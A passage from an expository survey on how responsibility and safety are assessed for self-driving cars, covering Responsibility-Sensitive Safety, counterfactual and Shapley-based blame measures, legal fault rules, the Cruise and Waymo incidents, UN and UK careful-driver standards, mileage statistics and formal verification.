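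A vehicle is at fault for a crash if it helped cause the crash and violated a standard of conduct. The ego vehicle's braking helped cause the crash but broke no rule, so the vehicle was not at fault for braking. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) treat causal responsibility as a possible prerequisite for blame and liability. They note that RSS assigns responsibility without explicitly considering causes.

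### Responsibility under RSS

Suppose two cars collide at time t, and let t_b be the moment when the distance between them last became unsafe before the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a car as responsible for the crash if it failed to follow the proper response at any time between t_b and t. Their paper calls t_b the *blame time* in an early version and the *danger threshold* in a later one.

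With the parameters of the first worked example, the taxi needed a gap of 29.35 metres but had only 15, so the situation was already dangerous before the van moved. The taxi is responsible because it should have been braking to restore the distance. The ego vehicle, as the car in front, only had to avoid braking harder than b_max, which is 8 metres per second squared. If it had braked at 9, both cars would be responsible, which the definition allows.

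The definition covers only the two cars that collide, so the van gets no verdict, even though it cut in too closely. A police officer would probably investigate the van first.

The definition improves on the rule of thumb that the car behind is always responsible. If a driver suddenly reverses into a parking space and hits the car behind, the two cars were moving towards each other, so the rule for following cars doesn't apply. The early version also required a driver who had done nothing wrong to brake by at least a set amount after another car cut in unsafely. In the example, the ego vehicle therefore had to brake, even though the van had created the danger.

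Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that two extreme definitions of fault would be easy to write. Always blaming the self-driving car would never excuse it wrongly but would make it useless in traffic, while never blaming it would let it drive freely but contradict human judgement. RSS has to lie between these extremes.

Later formal work proves less about responsibility than about safety. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, proves that a particular manoeuvre is safe and then argues that it also satisfies the model's responsibility principles. The paper calls this argument informal because the principles are not formally defined conditions, but considers such arguments useful for explaining a car's behaviour to the public and for attributing liability. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B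 Refinement* (2024) sets the responsibility principles aside and focuses on proving safety.

### Does every crash have a responsible party?

A good rule should identify at least one responsible party for every crash, because a rule that never held anyone responsible would be easy to satisfy and would prevent nothing.

If cars know each other's positions and speeds exactly, RSS passes this test wherever its safety theorem holds. Under those conditions, two cars that both respond properly never collide, so after a collision at least one of them must have failed to respond properly.

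Computer-checked proofs support this for simple roads. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that two cars in one lane never collide if they keep to the RSS limits. *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP* (Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, 2023) uses another prover, Isabelle, for lanes with two or more cars. Their assumptions include perfect sensors and drivers who all follow the same strategy.

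To account for the slight delay in real sensors, *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) rewrites the RSS rules so that each car acts on information up to ρ seconds old. Two cars may then disagree about when the situation became dangerous, and it is no longer obvious that a crash has a blame time. A car that follows the policy is still never responsible, by definition. Whether every crash has at least one responsible party is harder to settle, and Roohi and colleagues posed it as an open problem.

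Nobody appears to have published an answer to the open problem. Roohi and colleagues argue informally that delays will make rule-following cars crash, because the original safe distance doesn't allow for late information. If they are right, the answer is no, and the numbers from the first worked example support this.

Both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 29.35 metres, and the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which it is allowed to do. For the first half second, the rear car still sees the earlier, safe situation and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. It then detects the danger but keeps accelerating for another half second, its permitted response time. After that, it brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

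Rear car's travel: 21 metres in the first second, then 22²/10 = 48.4 metres, for a total of 69.4

Available distance: 29.35 + 25 = 54.35 metres

The rear car hits the front car at about 44 kilometres an hour. Under these definitions, neither car is responsible, because the front car never exceeded its braking limit and the rear car did everything required of it once it could see the danger.

The obvious fix is to count both delays in ρ. With ρ = 1 second, the safe gap becomes 44.40 metres and the rear car stops in time. Crisafulli and colleagues do this by defining the reaction time to include sensing, processing and communication. But Roohi and colleagues were unsure whether a sufficient distance always exists, because their version of the rules limits a car's acceleration only while the situation is dangerous. A car that has not yet detected the danger could accelerate without restriction.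 The model by Strauss and Mitsch avoids this problem by limiting acceleration at all times.

Koopman and colleagues warn that the environment can also make a situation unsafe while every vehicle is following RSS, so allowing for delays does not settle every case.

### Would the crash have happened otherwise?

Another approach is to ask what would have happened if a driver had acted differently. This *counterfactual* test makes the link to causation explicit.

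Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, apply a strict test of responsibility to a crash that injured Naumov's uncle. The uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. In their model, the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so the collision happened whether or not its driver braked. Under their test, a person is responsible for an outcome only if some available action would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. The uncle is responsible because he could have driven on, while the lorry driver is not because he had no such action.

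Most people would find this perverse, and RSS would reverse it. The result arises because the model starts at a moment when the lorry driver's only two options, braking or continuing, both lead to a crash. If the model started ten seconds earlier and included the option of keeping a longer gap, the lorry driver could have prevented the crash and would also be responsible.

The test can also leave nobody responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call a *responsibility gap*. Their example is a prisoner who escapes execution only if a clemency board and a governor both support him. Similarly, suppose two cars approach a fallen cyclist from opposite directions, and she survives only if both stop. If neither stops, neither driver could have guaranteed her survival by stopping. The opposite problem is *diffusion*, in which several people could each have prevented the outcome and each can blame the others.

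Checking a system for gaps and diffusion is computationally hard. Jiang and Naumov study the simple case in which each participant acts once, in a fixed order. They prove that deciding whether gaps are impossible is Π₃-complete, and that deciding whether diffusion is impossible is Π₂-complete. Computer scientists believe no efficient procedure exists for problems this hard. Checking that a system is free of both is only Π₂-complete, so the combined question is easier than the question about gaps alone.

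*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) shows how the choice of alternative affects the testing of self-driving cars. The method replays a simulated crash with the other car's movement fixed and changes only what the tested car does. It distinguishes two questions:

- Could any permitted way of driving have avoided the crash?
- Could the car have avoided it by changing only its speed, along the same path?

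A crash that braking could not have prevented may still have been preventable, because the car might have steered clear. The replay tests only one particular braking rule. If that rule avoids the crash, the crash was preventable, but if it fails, a different response might still have worked. The replay therefore gives only a lower bound on how many crashes the car could have prevented.

Keeping the other car's movement fixed is a further simplification. If the ego vehicle in the opening example had moved to the hard shoulder, the taxi driver might have followed it, braked earlier or hit the van, and nobody can tell which from a recording.

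### Degrees of responsibility

When several drivers contribute to a crash, a yes-or-no verdict loses information. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure shares.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out the result of a joint effort. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. Even if they brake, the first car fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They collide only if neither stops, and in this example neither brakes.

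The method first calculates the chance of a crash for each combination, with any car that is left out doing its best to avoid one:

| Cars that do as they actually did | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither (both brake) | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both (neither brakes) | 1 |

It then averages how much each car adds to that chance, depending on whether the method counts it before or after the other:

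First car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that would have existed even if both had braked, and the method assigns it to nobody. The first car gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping.

This fits the idea that those who can do more should do more, but it can reward neglect. If the second car has worn tyres and so fails to stop with probability 0.9, its share drops from 0.24 to 0.06, and the first car's rises to 0.76. To avoid this, the model would have to include the decision to drive on bad tyres. Mu and Najib do not claim to have a definitive account of responsibility or to formalise moral responsibility. Their more practical result is that a model checker can test statements about these shares, and that this is no harder in principle than checking statements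 in the logic they built on.

George and colleagues measure how much one road user limits another's options. Their measure, *feasible action-space reduction* or FeAR, works in these steps:

1. List the accelerations, in every direction, that the affected road user could choose over a short period, and divide them into small cells.
2. Mark a cell as feasible if none of its accelerations leads to a collision, given what everyone else actually does.
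3. Add up the feasible cells to get V_actual.
4. Replace the other road user's action with the one that people would normally expect, and count again to get V_expected.
5. Calculate (V_expected − V_actual) / V_expected.

A positive score means the action took options away, and a negative score means it added some. The measure limits scores to between −1 and 1. In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30 per cent of her options, so it scores 0.3. She slows down, giving the robot 10 per cent more options, so she scores −0.1.

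The expected action strongly affects the scores, as in the crash with the taxi. Suppose each driver has 100 cells. The ego vehicle has 60 feasible cells after the van cuts in and would have had 80 if the van had stayed in its lane, so the van scores (80 − 60)/80 = 0.25. The taxi has 42 feasible cells when the ego vehicle brakes and would have had 70 if the ego vehicle had held its speed. If people expect drivers to hold their speed, the ego vehicle scores (70 − 42)/70 = 0.4. The taxi was holding its speed at that moment, so it scores zero.

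If people instead expect everyone to follow RSS, the ego vehicle did what they expected and scores zero. The taxi should have been dropping back. If dropping back would have given the ego vehicle 75 feasible cells, the taxi scores (75 − 60)/75 = 0.2.

| Driver | Expected to hold speed and lane | Expected to follow RSS |
|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ego vehicle | 0.4 | 0 |
| Taxi | 0 | 0.2 |

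The counts are invented, but they show that changing the expected action can reverse the result. In the same crash, the ego vehicle is the most responsible driver under one expectation and not responsible at all under the other. George and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest RSS as one possible source of expected actions for vehicles.

The measure can also miss shared responsibility. If two cars converge on a stationary one from both sides, each scores zero because the other would still hit it if that car were removed. George and colleagues recommend measures of group responsibility for such cases.

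Teng, Li and Huang (2026) try to depend less on a single chosen alternative in *CARGO*, which trains self-driving cars in simulation to merge from a ramp. They measure one car's influence on another by comparing the first car's action with the average over all its possible actions: changing lane left or right, accelerating, braking or holding its speed. They measure responsibility separately, as the extra risk of a very bad outcome compared with a safe reference policy. In dense traffic, the method cut the crash rate by 56 per cent relative to the best competing method.

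That result shows the measure is useful for training, but it doesn't show that the cars assign responsibility as a court or a bystander would. Averaging also gives equal weight to alternatives that no sensible driver would consider, such as changing lane into a barrier. Someone also had to choose the safe reference policy, which is a standard of conduct.

Researchers can also learn from data how people share the work of avoiding each other. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) does this for scenes with varying numbers of road users. Its predictions matched the researchers' intuition in a real driving scene. But ordinary traffic has few moments when responsibility is in dispute, and most of the real-world recordings showed vehicles moving at constant speed, so there was little variety in who was responsible.

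### How people assign blame

Whether RSS agrees with human judgement depends on how people judge crashes that involve machines. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about imagined crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation.

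De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, studied crashes in which the self-driving car was not at fault. Across three experiments, participants held the car's maker more liable than the maker or driver of an ordinary car in the same position. They also paid more attention to the self-driving car and were more inclined to imagine what it might have done differently.

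The results concern different situations, although they seem to conflict. In the first, a negligent human in the self-driving car is blamed. In the second, the self-driving car is an unusual participant in a crash caused by someone else's mistake. Both studies rely on short descriptions of hypothetical crashes, and jurors who hear days of evidence may judge differently.

The second finding is still a problem for RSS. Under the model, a car that responded properly is not at fault, whether a person or a computer was driving. If people look harder for alternatives when a computer is driving, they are applying a different counterfactual test to it, and a proof that it responded properly may not persuade them.

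### How the law divides fault

Courts have long dealt with crashes that have several causes. In much of the world they assign each party a percentage of the fault and reduce its compensation accordingly.

American states differ in how they use the percentages of fault. California lets an injured party recover the part of the loss that others caused, however large its own share. Texas does the same, except that a party more than 50 per cent at fault recovers nothing. Maryland keeps an older rule that normally denies compensation to an injured party whose own fault contributed to the crash at all.

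Suppose a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault for the opening crash on the taxi, 30 per cent on the van and 10 per cent on the self-driving car, for braking harder than it needed to. Each owner of a damaged car claims $10,000:

| Owner | California | Texas | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car (10 per cent) | $9,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Taxi (60 per cent) | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |

The van gets a share of the fault although it touched nobody, which RSS doesn't allow for. A finding of 10 per cent fault matters little in California but can decide the case in Maryland. A company that operates in several states would therefore value a proof that its car did nothing wrong much more in some states than in others.

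German law separates payment from fault further. A vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injury and damage that its operation causes, whether or not anyone drove badly. When two vehicles collide, courts divide the loss mainly by how much each contributed to it, and the ordinary danger of operating a car can count as a contribution. A keeper can escape a share by showing that even an ideal driver could not have avoided the crash, which is a stricter test than obeying the traffic rules.

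A driverless car has no driver who could pay damages. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers for now.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian entered the crossing at Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco against the signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

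The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, which published the firm's report in January 2024. The firm found that the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after such an impact to avoid blocking traffic.

A single verdict on this crash would leave out most of what matters. The Nissan's driver started the sequence, so under a counterfactual test that driver is a cause of everything that followed. Under RSS, the Cruise car was probably not responsible for its first contact with the pedestrian, because she landed in its path with almost no warning and a car is allowed a response time before it must brake.

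Under RSS, the car is responsible for the dragging even if it was blameless in the first stage. RSS forbids a stationary car to move off in a dangerous situation, and the pedestrian was under the car, still in contact with it, when it started to move. The system seems to have misidentified what had happened and followed a rule that was reasonable for a different kind of crash. A proof that assumes accurate sensing would have missed this error.

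Cruise's own conduct added to the blame. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe for public operation and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had tried to influence a federal investigation by submitting a false report that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. A large part of the public case against Cruise therefore concerned what it told regulators, which no specification for a driving policy covers.

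### Blameless cars that provoke crashes

A car could also satisfy every rule about responsibility and still make the roads more dangerous. Carr, Wongpiromsarn and Topcu, in *Quantifying Faulty Assumptions in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), argue that self-driving cars tend to be more cautious than the average human driver and that this can backfire. If a car slows down in case a pedestrian steps into the road, an impatient driver behind may overtake dangerously, or the pedestrian may take the slowing as an invitation to cross. So self-driving cars might directly cause fewer crashes than human drivers do but lead to more crashes overall.

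They support this with a model of two cars approaching a crossing, one behind the other. Each car estimates the probability p that a pedestrian will move and assumes the other has made the same estimate. In a simpler version with one car, the best action just before the crossing changes from going to stopping when p reaches 0.5. Suppose both cars use this threshold, but the front car estimates p at 0.6 and the rear car at 0.4. Each takes the best action according to its own estimate, so the front car stops while the rear car expects it to continue and drives into it.

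The method calculates how much such disagreements lower the chance that everyone gets through safely. For a model with 187,522 states, the check took less than two minutes. The method shows how caution can provoke a crash, but not how often this happens. Carr and colleagues also cite many reports of other drivers hitting self-driving cars from behind. People hit human-driven cars from behind too, so only a comparison of rates on similar roads could show whether self-driving cars are hit this way more often.

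As a criticism of RSS, however, the objection holds without crash statistics. In the opening example, braking at 5 metres per second squared instead of 6 avoids a collision with the taxi, but under RSS the ego vehicle is blameless either way. A tailgater would also be responsible if the car braked at 6 for a shadow instead of a van. In the German recordings that Esterle and colleagues studied, drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8 per cent of the time. At that rate, a car that brakes hard without need 100 times would do so in front of a tailgater about eight times, and under RSS the other driver would be responsible for any resulting crash.

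Designers can add a rule against this:

□ ( hard-braking → hazard-ahead )

The rule would have to define a hazard, and a car that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian would still satisfy it according to its own sensors. A measure such as FeAR would at least distinguish gentle braking from hard braking, because hard braking leaves the driver behind fewer options.

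## Comparing the car with human drivers

When regulators decide whether a self-driving car may use the road, most ask whether it drives at least as well as a person. They rarely ask for proof that it will never cause a crash. One way to answer is to work out what a careful driver would have done in a single dangerous moment. Another is to compare the car's crash rate over many millions of miles with the human rate.

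### The careful driver in law

International vehicle rules adopted the careful human driver as a standard in 2021 through UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway without constant supervision. The regulation first applied up to 60 kilometres an hour and now applies up to 130. Some of its requirements are numerical. At 60 kilometres an hour, for example, the car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead, according to the text in the legal database Lexploria. RSS would require about 22 metres with the parameters of its first worked example. For conditions without a specific rule, the regulation requires the car to do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

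Britain has put nearly the same words into a statute. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads safer with them than without them. In August 2026, the official online text still marked the section as not yet in force.

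The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) includes a draft Statement of Safety Principles, which contains ten principles. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for comments. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* sets the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

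In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules approved two broader texts for cars that do all the driving under set conditions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ. The first, now called Regulation 185, binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include EU members and Japan. The second, Global Technical Regulation 26, is a template that countries such as the United States and China may turn into national rules.

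Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. This is later than the estimate in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), which predicted that the rules would enter into force within about a month.

Regulation 185 also requires the car to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, but only as a general concept. The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* explain that the new texts depend less on pass-or-fail tests than earlier rules did, and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written argument that the car is safe, and monitoring on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to let manufacturers either model a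 reference driver or describe good driving behaviour, without presuming either approach to be better.

The Dutch vehicle authority is considering the second approach for lane-keeping systems. According to the Department for Transport, the authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner. An examiner can recognise such driving from the passenger seat, but testing for it in a computer simulation requires numerical criteria.

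### Turning the driver into a formula

Regulation 157 supplies those numbers for a *cut-in*, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, describe how its simulated human driver reacts:

1. The driver ignores the first 0.375 metres of sideways movement, because cars wander that much within their lanes.
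2. After another 0.72 metres, the driver perceives a risk.
3. For the next 0.75 seconds, the driver only lifts a foot off the accelerator, which slows the car at 0.4 metres per second squared.
4. The driver then brakes, reaching 7.59 metres per second squared after 0.6 seconds, but only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour and the other car at 10, so the gap closes at 13.9 metres per second. From the moment the simulated driver perceives the risk, the gap shrinks by

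10.3 metres (reacting) + 7.7 metres (brakes building up) + 8.4 metres (full braking) = 26.4 metres

If the gap was larger than this, the crash is *preventable*, and a self-driving car has to avoid it. If it was smaller, the crash is *unpreventable*, and the regulation doesn't require the car to avoid it. Like a binary specification, this test has only two outcomes, but it classifies the situation and doesn't prescribe how the car responds.

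The regulation also has a simpler formula, based on what an automated system should manage. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, in seconds, is greater than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the closing speed, 6 is the assumed braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 seconds is the delay before the car reaches that rate. In the example, the limit is 1.51 seconds, or a gap of 20.9 metres. The calculation starts when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, provided its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

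### Where the driver models disagree

Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre compared these two models with a driver who follows RSS and a fourth model of their own. Their *fuzzy* driver brakes gently when a conflict is developing and harder as it becomes urgent, whereas the other three either brake fully or don't brake at all. For each pair of speeds in the slower tests, the researchers tested 1,080 cut-ins, varying the gap from 1 to 60 metres and the other car's sideways speed from 0.1 to 1.8 metres per second.

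The regulation's two models gave similar results. When the other car moved over slowly, RSS and the fuzzy model differed from them at large gaps, and RSS differed from all the other models at small gaps.

Two cut-ins calculated with the study's parameters show both disagreements. In each, the ego vehicle is again travelling at 60 kilometres an hour and the other car at 10. The other car starts 1.6 metres to the side and drifts over at half a metre per second, so the cars would touch after 3.2 seconds if they were side by side. Both cars are 4.5 metres long.

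| Gap at the start | Regulation's human driver | RSS driver | Fuzzy driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | Hits the other car | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| 20 metres | Passes safely | Brakes and is hit | Passes safely |

When the gap is 50 metres, the regulation's driver takes 2.2 seconds to perceive the risk. By then the gap is under 20 metres, and the cars collide at about 37 kilometres an hour. The RSS driver responds as soon as the gap falls below 42.5 metres and stops closing in with 15 metres left between the cars.

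At 20 metres, a car that simply holds its speed is past the other after 2.1 seconds, well before the drift brings them together. The RSS driver brakes because the distance is already unsafe. The two cars reach the same speed when they are partly alongside each other, and the slower one then drifts into the ego vehicle. RSS would not hold the ego vehicle responsible, since it responded properly. (The simulated RSS driver can only brake, so it doesn't use the rule about evasive manoeuvres.)

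A manufacturer whose car was judged against the regulation's driver model would be excused for the first crash but not the second. Using RSS instead would reverse both verdicts, so the choice of model determines which crashes are excused.

Mattas and colleagues used drone recordings of German motorways near Cologne to study how people drive. In three cut-ins they show in detail, the driver behind began slowing gently a few seconds before the other car reached the lane marking. They conclude that the regulation's models leave out defensive driving, which human drivers are plainly capable of. However, the recordings contain no crashes, and the researchers describe their sample as small. They were also recommending their own model, which a later version of the regulation adopted as a second reference driver.

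*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested the two reference drivers on harder cases, 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded everyday driving. One model generally braked later than the real drivers, and in three cases it crashed where the person had not. The other generally braked much earlier than the real drivers and may be too sensitive to sideways movement. The model that braked late is presumably the regulation's original driver, given what Mattas and colleagues found. On this evidence, a self-driving car could match that driver and still crash where ordinary people did not.

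### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child, who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. The company estimated, using its own peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

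The difference is large for the child, because a car has more than five times as much energy at 14 miles an hour as at 6. A small advantage in reaction time is enough to produce this difference in speed. If the car and the human driver both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the human in this comparison starts braking about a quarter of a second after the car does, which is entirely plausible.

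The comparison starts when the child appears, with both drivers already travelling at 17 miles an hour. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier after seeing double-parked cars outside a school. With the same brakes and the same late reaction, a person driving at 10 miles an hour would have stopped before reaching the child. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for the place and the time of day.

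Waymo's claim can be true even if the car didn't drive as a careful person would. Comparing the car with a reference driver who starts at the same speed tests the car's reactions, but not its earlier choices, including that speed. The British draft covers those choices, because its third principle requires vehicles to predict hazards as well as respond to them. It doesn't give a speed for passing a school, though, so an assessor would have to judge what speed was careful.

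### How many miles without a crash

We can compare how often the fleet and human drivers crash without deciding what a careful driver would have done. This comparison is difficult because serious crashes are rare.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this difficulty to argue for a formal model such as RSS. Suppose a car has a fatal accident with probability p in any hour of driving, and that the hours are independent. The chance that it drives m hours without one is

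(1 − p)^m

If a car has probability p of a fatal accident in each hour of driving, a natural test is to drive it for 1/p hours, in which it would have one fatal accident on average. The chance of it having none in that time is (1 − p)^(1/p), which for small p is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. The proven lower limit for every p below 0.1 is 1/e², or about 14 per cent. So for small p, the test would fail to distinguish this car from one that never has a fatal accident more than a third of the time. Even a car twice as dangerous would pass about one time in seven.

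"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a test of a million hours covers 30 million miles. The paper assumes that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer than people, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles. Both distances are minimums. To reduce the chance of wrongly passing a car with the accident rate in question to 5 per cent, the test needs about three times as many miles, or 90 million and 90 billion.

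Human drivers may also be safer than this assumes. Mattas and colleagues cite an estimate of one fatal crash per 3.4 million hours of driving, or about 100 million miles at the same speed. At that rate, a fleet would need to drive roughly 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that simulated miles don't solve the problem, even though they are easy to accumulate. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator correctly predicts the crash rate of one driving policy. They then change the policy, and once in a hundred million times the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The old policy never performed this manoeuvre, so the simulated drivers may not react to it as people would, and the simulator could get the new policy's crash rate wrong.

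Near misses are another substitute, since they happen far more often than crashes. A European Commission study from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, used recordings of human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When the researchers compared a crash with ordinary driving, they could use the distance to the vehicle ahead to identify the crash as riskier about 88 per cent of the time. That is useful for monitoring, but the data came from human drivers. Self-driving cars may have different kinds of near misses and crashes, and Mattas and colleagues warn that the link between the two could change.

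### What 270 million miles can show

The argument dates from 2017, when 30 million miles seemed like a lot. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 56.7 million miles by January 2025. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million miles through June 2026. Between those dates the fleet averaged about 12.5 million miles a month, so it now covers 30 million in about ten weeks. At that pace, 30 billion miles would take about 200 years.

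Waymo found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. If people driving in the same places had, for illustration, four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and a fleet with 82 per cent fewer would have about 194. Random variation in a count of 194 is typically around 14, far less than the difference of 886.

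A more serious possibility is that the human crash rate is wrong. Police never hear of some minor crashes, and a city centre at night is riskier than a quiet suburb. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in similar places, but the company chose the method and has an interest in the result. Insurance claims provide a partial check, because people who want money have a reason to report a crash. The Department for Transport cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries, though Waymo supplied the data for that study too. Still, to cancel an advantage of 82 per cent, the human rate would have to be overstated more than fivefold, which seems unlikely.

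The data show much less about deaths. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had two or three in 270 million. If a fleet had one, or four, that could easily be luck. At the rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume, human drivers would have had nine fatal crashes, and a fleet with only one would look clearly safer. Whether the record is evidence about deaths therefore depends on which human rate is right. A plain count also includes crashes like the one at Sixth and Harrison streets in San Francisco, in which the Waymo was standing still. With so few deaths, one such crash can change the result.

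Software updates also make a fleet's past miles harder to interpret. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that after a change to even one line of planning code, the count of miles must restart from zero, because the change may have introduced a new fault. Applied strictly, this rule would make any fleet record worthless within weeks. But most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, so the old miles are still some evidence about the new version, though nobody can say exactly how much.

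Crash counts would quickly reveal an update that made the cars much more dangerous, but a slightly harmful update could go unnoticed for years. In the illustration above, the fleet has about nine injury crashes a month. An update that doubled the rate would produce about eighteen, which would stand out within a month or two. An update that raised the rate by 10 per cent would add fewer than one a month, and the increase would take about three and a half years to exceed the usual random variation.

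Crash counts also miss faults that haven't yet hurt anyone. In 2026, Waymo's cars were driving into closed freeway lanes while the company's injury figures were excellent, and the crash count included no collisions from those events.

### Is a human driver too low a bar?

Some people who answered the British government's call for evidence objected that "careful and competent" is not a high standard even for people, and is unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the standard and 39 per cent opposed it.

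Differences in reaction time support the objection. In the cut-in at 60 kilometres an hour, the simulated human needs a gap of 26.4 metres. A computer with the same brakes that started braking after a tenth of a second would need about 18 metres. If the gap is 22 metres, the computer could prevent the crash, but a standard based on the simulated human would not require it to. The regulation's other formula, which assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds, reduces this difference but does not remove it.

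The Department for Transport replies that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or reckless. It adds that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would depart from the UN's and delay the benefits. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because British trials will be too small to show whether a car meets such a target, and the result would arrive long after the government had to decide whether to authorise the car.

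Whether the argument about delay holds depends on how long the delay would be. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes a year on some set of roads. Cars that meet the lower standard would have 50 and are ready now, while cars that meet a stricter one would have 25 but arrive later. Over ten years, the lower standard leads to 500 crashes. The stricter one leads to 475 if people keep driving for three years before the cars arrive, and 550 if they keep driving for four. The department gives no estimate of the delay, so waiting for the stricter standard could lead to either more or fewer crashes.

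The law allows a higher standard than the human one. The Act calls for safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful drivers, and the transport secretary may revise the principles later. A government could admit cars at the human level and then require more of them as fleets accumulate miles. It would have to define the higher standard first. The department claims that no one can measure such a standard, but that claim is weaker for reaction times than for driving as a whole. A rule that a car must begin to brake within a given fraction of a second is easy to write and to test on a track, while a rule that it must drive past a school more carefully than a careful person would is not.

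## Theorem proving, model checking and reachability analysis

The proof behind RSS is short enough for a person to check, but it covers only simple movements such as following another car. Lane changes and junctions involve many more cases, and people checking long proofs by hand tend to overlook some. Researchers therefore use *theorem provers* (software that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic), model checkers such as UPPAAL, and *reachability analysis* programs, which calculate reachable sets.

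### Proving that a distance is safe

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead in case it suddenly slows down or stops. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, notes that an earlier project that verified a controller with UPPAAL assumed five metres was enough. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in less than a fifth of a second.

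In his thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Rizaldi used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. Its language, higher-order logic, can express statements about functions, such as a car's position over time, and its large library contains proved results in calculus and geometry. Rizaldi modelled the ego vehicle and the car in front, then proved that a formula for the safe distance between them is correct.

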